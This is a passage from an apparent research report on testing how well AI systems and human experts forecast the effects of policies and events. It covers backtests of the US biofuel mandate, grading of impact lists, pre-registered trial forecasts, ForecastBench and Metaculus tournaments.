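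People's memory of their own forecasts is no more reliable. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An economist who says today that the failure of cellulosic fuel was obvious in 2010 may sincerely believe it, but only a document dated from that time can show that the economist expected it.

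The archive for the biofuel mandate is unusually rich. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard RFS2 Final Rule Additional Resources* lists an impact analysis of 1,109 pages and a further 1,030 pages on public comments. The comments matter because they include predictions from outside the agency, but many came from organizations with a stake in the result, and a company may exaggerate a cost it hopes to avoid. For a test dated 2007, the nearest official forecast would be EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007), completed that April, but it assessed the first mandate, which required only about 7 billion gallons by 2012.

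Archived forecasts may also not cover what the examiner wants to test. EPA estimated the effects of using 36 billion gallons in 2022, but did not publish a probability that the country would use that much. The planner should therefore make one forecast that assumes full use and another that does not. Only the first is comparable with EPA's, and it is hard to score because actual use was 20 billion gallons. The second can be scored on the mandate's shortfall, the clearest outcome of all, but there is no official forecast of the 2022 shortfall to compare it with. Some of the public comments may contain an unofficial one.

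### What counts as the truth

Later estimates of several of the most important effects differ widely, so the examiner has to choose between them. The table also includes GREET, Argonne National Laboratory's model of fuel emissions. Lark and colleagues report its default figures for 2020.

| Outcome | EPA's 2010 analysis | Lark and colleagues | Another later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel used in 2022 | 36 billion gallons (assumed) | none | 20 billion gallons (Gerveni and colleagues) |
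| Effect of the mandate on corn prices | up 8.2% | up 31% | crop prices up about 0.1 to 0.6% (Taheripour and colleagues) |
| US land-use emissions per megajoule of ethanol | −3.8 g | 38.7 g | 2.0 g (GREET) |
| Corn ethanol compared with gasoline | 21% lower | 24% higher | 42% lower (GREET) |

The price figures differ only partly because of disagreement about the facts, since they also cover different periods and compare the mandate with different alternatives. Even so, the choice of figure could easily reverse the result of a test. An AI planner that had predicted a 15 per cent rise in corn prices would beat EPA if the true effect was 31 per cent, because it would have missed by 16 percentage points and EPA by about 23. If the true effect was 0.6 per cent, EPA would win, with a miss of about 8 points against the planner's 14 or so.

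Choosing Lark and colleagues' estimate would not settle the matter either. Their confidence interval runs from 5 to 70 per cent, so it does not rule out EPA's 8.2 per cent. Their emissions result also depends on which analysis they use. When they put their land-use figure into GREET instead of EPA's analysis, ethanol's emissions came out 3 per cent below gasoline's.

Counting studies is a poor way to settle such disputes, because studies may share methods or authors. Lade and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Carter, Rausser and Smith that also found corn prices over 30 per cent higher. Aaron Smith co-wrote both that paper and Lark and colleagues' study, so the two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. On the other side, Taheripour and colleagues rely partly on a trade model called GTAP-BIO. In their reply to Alarcon Falconi, Lark and colleagues say that industry supports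 GTAP and that subjective choices about land have lowered its emissions estimates.

Before anyone makes a forecast, the examiner should decide which studies are credible enough, preferably with help from economists who won't see the forecasts. The examiner can then score both sides against each study and count a win only if it holds for all of them. In the example above, neither side would win on corn prices. This discards some information, but it prevents examiners from choosing the study that favors the side they prefer.

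Asking about a narrower effect can also reduce the disagreement. *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US* describes studies estimating that farmers add 0.5 to 0.95 million acres of cropland for each extra billion gallons of ethanol. Those estimates differ by less than a factor of two, whereas estimates of the mandate's effect on crop prices differ by a factor of 50 or more. Researchers agree much more closely on how ethanol affects land use than on how much ethanol the mandate caused. A test could ask the two questions separately, although a government deciding whether to adopt a mandate needs to know both answers.

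### Grading effects that nobody asked about

So far the examiner has chosen the outcomes, but a planner should also be able to name side effects without prompting. Suppose researchers later documented 12 side effects of a policy, and an AI planner lists 60 possible effects, nine of which match. Its recall, the share of documented effects it named, is 75 per cent. Its precision, the share of its list that matched, is 15 per cent. An archived human report lists 15 effects, six of which match, so its recall is 50 per cent and its precision is 40 per cent.

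The planner found more of the real effects, but it had four times as many chances to be right, and an official would have had to investigate 51 other items. Which list is better depends on how much harm a missed effect would do compared with the effort of checking a false alarm.

A fixed list length removes that advantage. An archived report can't be extended, so the planner should rank its predicted effects and submit only the first 15. If its nine matches were spread evenly through the 60, the first 15 would contain two or three, well below the report's six. If the planner ranked them well and seven were in the first 15, its recall would be 58 per cent and its precision 47 per cent, both higher than the report's. When the lists are the same length, the one with more matches has both higher recall and higher precision.

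The examiner also needs a strict definition of a match. A prediction should count only if it gives a direction and a mechanism and could have been wrong. "Farmers will plow up land they had set aside for conservation" meets that standard, but "The mandate will affect land use" doesn't, because it is true of almost any farm policy. If several predictions describe the same effect, one should count as a match and the rest as misses.

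Generic predictions can still match the answer key. One check is to grade the planner's list for a different policy, such as a farm subsidy, against the biofuel answer key. If that list matches three of the 12 effects, three matches on the biofuel list are not evidence of insight into biofuels. Graders should run the same check on the human report.

An unmatched prediction may still be correct if no one has studied it. Suppose researchers had looked for 11 of the planner's 51 unmatched items and found nothing, and had never investigated the other 40. Precision would be 9/20, or 45 per cent, among the studied items, compared with 15 per cent among all 60. The examiner should report both figures, because the 15 per cent figure counts every unstudied item as wrong and the 45 per cent figure leaves those items out.

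This problem would affect the biofuel test too. EPA's third report to Congress is more than 1,000 pages long and would be an obvious source for the answer key. But the 2007 law specified which subjects the agency had to cover, including air, water, soil and invasive species. A key based only on the report would omit effects in other areas, such as the cost of compliance. Those effects are also the most likely to test whether a planner can foresee what officials had not already considered.

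Counting matches also treats a small nuisance and a major harm as equal. The examiner could ask specialists to weight the effects by severity before they see either list. For the biofuel mandate, the weights would be controversial, because some studies find a small effect on food prices and others find a large one.

### Studies of impact lists and policy proposals

Researchers have had language models list possible impacts, but they have mostly graded the lists on how sensible they sound. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, collected descriptions of AI systems and their negative impacts from 17,590 news articles. They fine-tuned two models on these descriptions, including the small open model Mistral-7B, then gave models descriptions of other AI systems and asked for negative impacts. They graded the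 answers for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B's answers were similar in quality to GPT-4's and covered some kinds of impact that GPT-4 tended to miss.

Allaham and colleagues did not check whether the predicted impacts later occurred. The news articles they used would also be an incomplete record to score predictions against. They report that alienation and loss of agency appear in research on the harms of AI but not in the news coverage. A model that correctly predicted either would get no credit if it were scored against those articles.

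Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, studied policy proposals instead of impacts. They took all 61 papers that a Chinese social security journal published in 2024, removed those without new evidence or specific recommendations, and chose ten at random while keeping the topics varied. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 the text before each paper's recommendations and asked them to write new recommendations. Experts then compared these with the papers' own.

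The experts thought the models were good at systematic policy design but weak at handling complex social dynamics, competing interests and financial risks. They preferred DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4o on every dimension. Both models are now old, so the study's design is more useful than the ranking. Ke and colleagues' selection procedure is close to what a policy backtest needs, but their grading has the same limitation as Allaham and colleagues'. The experts judged the proposals on paper, and nobody knows what effects most of them would have had.

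Judging a forecast's plausibility is a weak substitute for checking it against outcomes. EPA's 2010 forecast was detailed and coherent, and outside experts had reviewed its emissions method. It would probably have scored well with the graders in either study, even though it assumed a cellulosic industry that never developed. Shu's policy simulator had an answer key that Shu had written. None of the three studies compared a model's list with effects that researchers had measured after a policy began.

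### Who does the grading

Deciding whether a prediction matches a documented effect takes judgment. Using a language model to do this for hundreds of predictions would be convenient, but it could favor the AI planner. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Earlier experiments on summarizing text found a similar bias in language models used as graders. None of these tasks involved policy forecasts, but a model grading a planner's list against an old government report could easily show the same bias.

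Using a grader from a different developer may help, although models from different companies can be biased toward the same style of writing. It is safer to have at least two people grade each list independently, without knowing who wrote it. Someone else should first rewrite both lists in the same plain format, because the planner's bullet points and the agency's legal language would otherwise reveal who wrote each one. A language model could still do the first round of grading if people check a random sample of its decisions, including rejected predictions.

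Human graders can also err because they know how the policy turned out. A vague warning of "disruption in agricultural markets" can look like a precise forecast to someone who has read about the rise in corn prices. The examiner should therefore write the matching rules, with examples of near misses, before anyone reads the lists.

The examiner can also measure how much style affects the grades by writing a few predictions from each side in two versions, one in the planner's style and one in the agency's, and giving the versions to different graders. If the same predictions earn more matches in the planner's wording, the grading is biased, and the planner's lead would have to exceed that difference to count as evidence of better foresight.

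## Predicting the measured effects of policies before results are published

Predicting a trial's unpublished results avoids most of the difficulties of the biofuel test. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so nobody has to choose between rival accounts of what would have happened without it. Results published after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data, and human experts can take the same test because they don't know the results.

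AI planners and human analysts can both work from a precise description of a trial. Many economists file a pre-registration, a public record of what a trial will do and measure, before they see its results. Some add a pre-analysis plan that sets out the statistics in detail.

### Forecasts from the plans of 36 papers

In the study published in November 2026, Vivalt turned registration documents into forecasting questions. Vivalt searched the American Economic Association's and the Open Science Framework's public registries for studies whose results first appeared in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 had suitable dates and enough detail. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the documents and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, without access to the finished papers. Each question names a treatment, an outcome, a group of people and a unit. One asks by how many percentage points certain treatments in a pricing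 experiment would change the probability that a visitor buys from a shop.

The models wrote 14,103 questions, but most had no matching figure in the finished papers. Vivalt matched the rest to results, converted the results to standard deviations of the outcome, and removed pairs in which the result did not answer the question. That left 1,459 questions, about a tenth of the total, from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged the matches did not see the forecasts, so they could not favor questions that the models had got right. But the test covers only outcomes that the researchers reported, and nobody knows how well the models would have done on the others.

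Vivalt screened for contamination at three stages. The first kept only papers released after the relevant model's stated cutoff. The second looked for individual findings that had come out earlier in companion papers, conference abstracts, seminar announcements, CVs or news reports. A single early finding was enough to exclude a paper. One trial with several treatment groups was excluded because a preprint had already given the results for one of them.

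At the third stage, Vivalt asked the models to report any result they recalled while forecasting. The models reported none for the 39 papers, though they reported some for papers Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. This last check is the weakest because Li and colleagues found that models rarely mention later knowledge in their reasoning, even when it affects their forecasts.

A comparison between models gives better reassurance about leaked results. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Vivalt tested it on papers from May onwards, without the gap of a few months that Paleka and colleagues recommend. Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well on the same questions, although its training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of those papers appeared. If leaked results explained Astra's accuracy, the older model should have done much worse.

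These are the mean squared errors on the papers from May onwards, where lower is better. The second column adjusts for the trials' sampling error and covers fewer questions because Vivalt could not find standard errors for some of them.

| Forecast | 862 questions, 21 papers | Adjusted, 538 questions, 19 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
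| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half the population. Most of the effects were small, however, and always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. A better measure of Astra's skill is that its mean squared error was 39 per cent lower than that simple rule's.

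An analyst forecasting a familiar kind of program would use a better rule and average earlier studies of the same program. Vivalt estimated this rule's accuracy from an older collection of studies covering 47 program-outcome pairs. The rule's mean squared error was 0.095, but the effects in that collection were larger than those in the papers from May onwards. When Vivalt rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the two sets of studies cover different programs. It is therefore still unclear whether Astra can beat a careful review of earlier evidence.

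The 862 questions also provide much less evidence than 862 independent questions would. A study of news subscriptions in Brazil supplied 319 of them and a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions supplied 275, while four papers supplied one each. Vivalt gives every paper equal weight so that the two large ones don't dominate the result, but the effective sample is still closer to 21 than to 862. Astra's error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out. The sample is smaller for newer models because fewer results have come out since their cutoffs.

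Some of the plans included findings from pilot studies, which made the task easier. The nursing home plan, for example, reported pilot differences between racial groups of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. A human analyst could use such figures too, but a government considering an untried policy may not have any. When Vivalt removed the papers with pilot findings, Astra's error rose to 0.023, against 0.038 for the average of the other papers, so pilot findings do not explain Astra's advantage.

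Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the reported effect 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, including Astra, the ranges contained between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the effects. GPT-5.1's contained only 65.3 per cent. The models' errors were generally larger where they gave wider ranges, so an official could treat a wide range as a warning. The ranges may be less reliable in other fields. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, the test on clinical trials, language models' 90 per cent ranges contained only 58 to 70 per cent of the results.

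Vivalt's study shows that recent models can forecast the results of economic trials better than simple statistical rules. It has no human comparison group, so it does not show whether the models forecast better than people.

### How well people predict trial results

The best human record comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict the results of their studies. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

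Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help. Tetlock and colleagues had found the same for forecasts about borders, though not for those about nuclear weapons. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people did well across many studies, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identify a group of them as "superforecasters". A test that recruits a few confident specialists could therefore understate how well people can forecast.

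Averaging experts' forecasts can make them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an online experiment, and the correlation between their average forecast and the results was 0.77. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasters. An AI planner could easily be more accurate than a typical expert but less accurate than the average of a panel.

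DellaVigna and Vivalt propose correcting forecasts by shrinking them. If past forecasts averaged twice the measured effect, for example, a new forecast of 0.30 might be reduced to 0.15. A comparison of AI planners and human analysts should correct both sides' forecasts this way, basing each correction on that side's own past errors. Otherwise an AI planner could win merely because its developers had trained it not to exaggerate, even though a simple formula could remove the exaggeration from the human forecasts.

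The figures from the two studies come from different trials, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than the platform's forecasters. The platform would be a good place to test this. New surveys there typically attract about 50 responses, which researchers collect before releasing results. An examiner could give each survey to several AI systems on the day it opens, with the same description that the human forecasters receive.

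### Simulated respondents against human forecasters

Direct comparisons exist for social science experiments. The largest one here is by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 play many different respondents rather than asking it to forecast the effects directly. Each simulated respondent read the material from one version of an experiment and answered its questions, and the difference in answers between versions was the forecast.

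These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested forecasts of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for these, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result for one large experiment, with a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

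Predictions can correlate highly with results and still have large errors, however. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley's commentary on the study. If three treatments change an outcome by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is perfect. But each error is as large as the effect itself, so the mean squared error is 0.047, the same as for predicting zero every time.

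A health ministry choosing the best of three leaflets only needs to know how their effects rank. To decide whether any leaflet is worth its cost, it also needs to know how large the effects are. Vivalt's models seem to have a much milder version of this problem. The line relating reported effects to Astra's forecasts had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that effects rose one-for-one with forecasts.

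Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The two must have made partly different mistakes, so a government whose AI planner matched its analysts would still have lost accuracy by dismissing the analysts. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and human forecasts may not improve a current model's predictions as much. That would be easy to test on the platform's surveys.

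### Twelve people and five changes to a platform

Survey experiments measure how people respond to a text or a question, rather than to a public policy. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to policy with a comparison based on real rule changes. The Chinese social network Weibo lets users attach corrections to other people's posts, and it changed the rules for this five times between November 2023 and October 2025. One change, in May 2025, introduced payments for approved corrections.

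For each change, the forecasters predicted what would happen to four measures of activity, such as the number of corrections submitted. They had to say whether each measure would rise, fall or stay about the same, first over days 1 to 14 and then over days 29 to 90. That makes 40 questions. Twelve people familiar with the system received the same policy texts and past data as four AI models:

| Forecaster | Days 1 to 14 | Days 29 to 90 | All 40 questions |
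|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Average of 12 people | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

Someone who always answered "rise" would have been right on 16 of the 40 questions, or 40 per cent, so the people had some skill and Astra had more. But Fan and colleagues report the average score of 12 individuals, not the score of their majority answer, which might have been higher. The 40 questions also concern only five events, and two of these, opening the system to more users and introducing payments, account for 13 of the 16 rises. A forecaster could have come close to a good score on the questions about those two changes by guessing that both would increase activity.

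All 40 outcomes came before GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff. The last rule change took effect on 14 October 2025, so its 90 days ended in January 2026, more than three months before the cutoff Vivalt lists for the model. The other models very probably trained on text from after the first three changes, whose outcomes were complete by July 2024. Fan and colleagues calculated the answers themselves from posts they had collected, so the models could not have memorized a published answer key, but they may have read how the payment scheme turned out. The 12 people also knew the system, and some may have remembered what happened. The test is therefore a backtest for both groups, and nobody has measured how much prior knowledge of the outcomes affected their forecasts.

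The answers also do not isolate the effect of each policy change. Fan and colleagues used activity before each change to project what would have happened without it, and counted a gap of more than 20 per cent from the projection as a rise or fall. In April 2024, Weibo only updated its description of the rules, and they could not confirm when any underlying change took effect. Submissions then fell well below the projection over both periods. A forecaster who answered "fall" gets credit, even though the new description may not have caused the fall.

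A model that predicted the direction of an effect correctly could still fail to predict how activity would develop from day to day. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues used each model to set up a simulation of the platform's contributors, then fitted it to data from the first 10 or 30 days after a change. The simulated daily figures for the following weeks barely tracked the real ones, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

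### Why a trial's result can differ from a policy's effect

A planner that forecast every trial perfectly could still be wrong about what happens when a government adopts the same program for everyone. A national policy changes the conditions in which everyone lives, whereas most trials treat few people and leave the rest of society as it was.

Let Y(d, s) be the average outcome when a share s of the population receives a program, with d equal to 1 for the people who receive it and 0 for those who don't. The trial and the policy then measure different things:

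trial effect = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), where s is close to 0

society-wide effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Suppose half of all unemployed people find work within a year without any help. In a small trial of interview training, 60 per cent of the trainees do. If everyone gets the training, they compete with one another for roughly the same number of vacancies, and perhaps 53 per cent find work. A planner that predicted a gain of 10 percentage points would be exactly right about the trial, but it would overstate the national gain of three points more than threefold.

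Prices cause the same problem. An ordinary trial could not have measured the biofuel mandate's effect on corn prices, because farmers in the treatment and control groups would have sold into the same market. Giving cash to every family might raise local rents, but a trial that gives it to a few hundred families does not. Large programs can also run short of good staff. *How Do Policymakers Update* notes that charities' pilot programs often have larger but less certain effects than other programs, and that programs often do worse when governments or charities expand them.

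Political reactions are even harder to capture. A trial's protocol fixes what participants receive and isn't at risk of repeal after an election, whereas real policies change under political pressure. EPA repeatedly lowered the volumes set by the biofuel law, so an analyst who had correctly predicted the effect of 36 billion gallons would have predicted an effect that never occurred. Forecasting a long-run effect therefore also requires some event forecasting, to judge whether the policy will survive and in what form.

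A student may feel left out if researchers take away only their phone, but if a school bans phones for everyone, students may start talking to one another at lunch. The effect of a school-wide ban could therefore be larger than a trial on individual students suggests, or even have the opposite sign. Norms also usually change too slowly for a trial to detect. A ten-year national ban might change what parents and teenagers regard as normal, and a comparison between schools over one or two years would miss most of that change.

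Vivalt's sample reflects these limits. It includes a three-month experiment on AI assistance for drafting patents, a two-year experiment with an AI tutor in schools, and surveys that test how people respond to information. Only two of the 36 papers study real policies without randomization, one on school phone bans and the other on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with US food aid. Together they supply 49 of the 1,459 questions, and only the 14 about sugary drinks are recent enough for Astra's test.

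Trial forecasts are still relevant to long-run effects, because a planner that cannot predict how several hundred people will respond to a program over a year is unlikely to predict how millions will respond over ten. Accurately forecasting trial results is close to a minimum requirement, and recent models appear to meet it. But this accuracy doesn't show how a planner would handle the additional steps between a trial's results and effects on a whole society, and officials made many of their worst errors about regulation in those steps.

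### Follow-ups that would narrow the gap

The simplest improvement is to forecast the later measurements of trials that have already begun. Some researchers return to participants after many years. Edward Miguel, Michael Walker, Uyanga Byambaa and colleagues have used the Social Science Prediction Platform to ask for forecasts of long-run cognitive performance and of effects on the next generation.

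Earlier results from such trials are usually public, so both sides would know them. The examiner should therefore add two baselines, one that assumes the last measured effect will continue unchanged and another that assumes it will disappear. If a job program raised earnings by 8 per cent after two years, the first baseline would predict an 8 per cent gain after ten years and the second would predict none. A planner shows foresight only if it can tell which effects will last, fade or grow.

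Examiners could also ask for forecasts of the same trial at one, five and ten years. Repeated measurements of one group would isolate the effect of the horizon, which comparisons across different trials confuse with the difficulty of the subject. Tetlock and colleagues asked about several horizons, so they could estimate how fast accuracy declined on nuclear weapons and borders. No similar estimate exists for treatment effects. In long follow-ups, however, participants drop out, and the control group disappears if the government later gives the program to everyone.

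Trials that randomize whole towns or labor markets would capture more of the society-wide effect. If researchers train 20 per cent of job seekers in some towns and 80 per cent in others, they can measure whether untrained people lose jobs to trained ones. Forecasters could then predict the effects on both groups, which would test whether a planner accounts for a program's effects on people who never took part. These trials would still miss effects on national prices and politics.

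Old records that nobody has analyzed may be the fastest way to test forecasts of long-run effects. The researchers who studied school phone bans had already obtained and prepared their data when they registered their plan, but they say they made their main choices before looking at any estimated effects. The same approach could work for a policy that only some US states adopted in 2014. Within months, researchers could publish their method, collect forecasts of the ten-year effect from AI planners and human analysts, and only then run the analysis.

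Neither the AI planners nor the human analysts could have read the estimate, because it would not exist yet. Both would know about the recessions, elections and amendments of the intervening years, so the test would mainly measure how well they predict a policy's effects rather than how well they predict events. The examiner would have to check that no earlier study had estimated a similar effect, and choose states whose records allow a credible comparison. But this test would let current models and living experts answer the same questions about slow effects of real policies, which neither trials nor backtests with vintage models can do at present.

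## Live forecasting tournaments between AI systems and skilled humans

AI systems and human experts already compete in live forecasting tournaments, though the questions are about events rather than the effects of policies. The organizers ask about something that has not happened yet, collect both sides' forecasts before a deadline, and score them once the outcome is known. This prevents hindsight or answers in an AI's training data from affecting the scores. Paleka and colleagues call this the ideal way to evaluate a forecasting system, but warn that it can take months or years.

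A live test can still mislead if one side can copy someone else's good forecast. Metaculus therefore hides its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems in its FutureEval tournaments. ForecastBench instead shows everyone a market price on half of the questions, which has caused much of the argument about its results.

### ForecastBench and the 2024 superforecasters

For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the two types. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates with figures from public data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One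 asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025. The halves count equally towards the overall score.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so they and today's AI systems have answered different questions. If recent questions happened to be easier, raw Brier scores would flatter the AI systems. The Institute corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty:

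adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − difficulty

On a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price is 0.6, a forecaster says 0.7 and the event happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

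Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did, adjusting for those forecasters' overall skill. This allows comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, but they can be compared through other models' answers. Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking becomes less certain when forecasters share few questions.

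The Institute reports the results on the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define this in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 0.5 gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100, but the score isn't a percentage of correct answers.

When the Institute adopted this scale in March 2026, the superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores and estimated that AI systems would match the superforecasters in May 2027. The Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, ten months earlier than that estimate.

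According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a human lead at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. The other systems had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a human lead is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, especially since the confidence intervals are wide and overlap substantially. The Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

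The AI systems did best on dataset questions, which mostly require looking up a data series and working out how often it has risen or fallen before. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that covers only these questions. Its rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it in March 2026, but only one still did in April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

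Market questions more often need judgment about one-off events, and the Institute considers them the better test of human-like skill. Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too, which no AI system had done before.

The Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

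### FutureEval and the professional forecasters

Metaculus collected new human forecasts for each of its comparisons. It chooses ten professionals, known as Pros, for their accuracy on the site and their clear explanations. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 tournament, in which the Pros and the bots shared 99 questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March.

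Ten bots formed the opposing team. Metaculus chose them by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not join the team by being lucky on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

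A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. For example, if the bots gave an event a 0.8 chance, the Pros gave it a 0.9 chance, and the event happened, the score would be about −11.8.

This formula heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the bots give each of several unlikely events a 1 per cent chance and the Pros give each 10 per cent. The bots gain about 9.5 points for each event that doesn't happen but lose about 230 for each one that does, so it takes about 24 correct forecasts to make up for one miss.

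*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each of six tournaments. The last column of the table converts each average into a rough estimate of how much less probability the bots gave to the actual outcome than the Pros did.

| Tournament | Average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? | Bots' probability compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
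| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 0.3% lower |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros in the first four tournaments, then almost caught up by spring 2026. The change between spring and summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

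The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so the results give no reason to think that either team is better. These figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points each way, so either team could still be giving the actual outcomes about 6 per cent more probability than the other. But a gap as large as the one in mid-2025 is very unlikely.

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament where people and bots compete as individuals. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a statistical tie. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete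 with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

He also says that these results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. They call for caution partly because people in the Cup answer very different numbers of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. But it also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

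### Ranking crowdfunding projects

Pros and superforecasters are unusually good at forecasting, but managers with no such record make many real decisions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared language models with managers and investors. The study used 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training cutoffs. During the fundraising, each model predicted which project in every possible pair would do better. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the resulting 870 comparisons produced a full ranking.

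The researchers recruited 346 managers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The managers compared pairs of projects using the same information the models received. Three investors with MBAs ranked all 30 projects under supervision and without access to technology.

After the projects closed, the researchers compared each ranking with the amounts raised. The correlations for the human evaluators ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. Several models scored above 0.60. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, while the strongest human forecaster did so for about 60 per cent.

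This is a large lead, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. But the result rests on only 30 projects from one website. Each project appears in 29 pairs, and one unexpected hit can make a forecaster wrong on all of them, so the number of comparisons overstates the size of the test. The managers were also not selected for their forecasting record. A ministry could not conclude from this test that a model would beat its best analysts.

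Csaszar and colleagues also found that neither pooled forecasts nor teams of people and AI beat the best single model. But they could identify the best model only after the results were in. Someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse model, so a pooled forecast could have been safer.

### The frozen baseline

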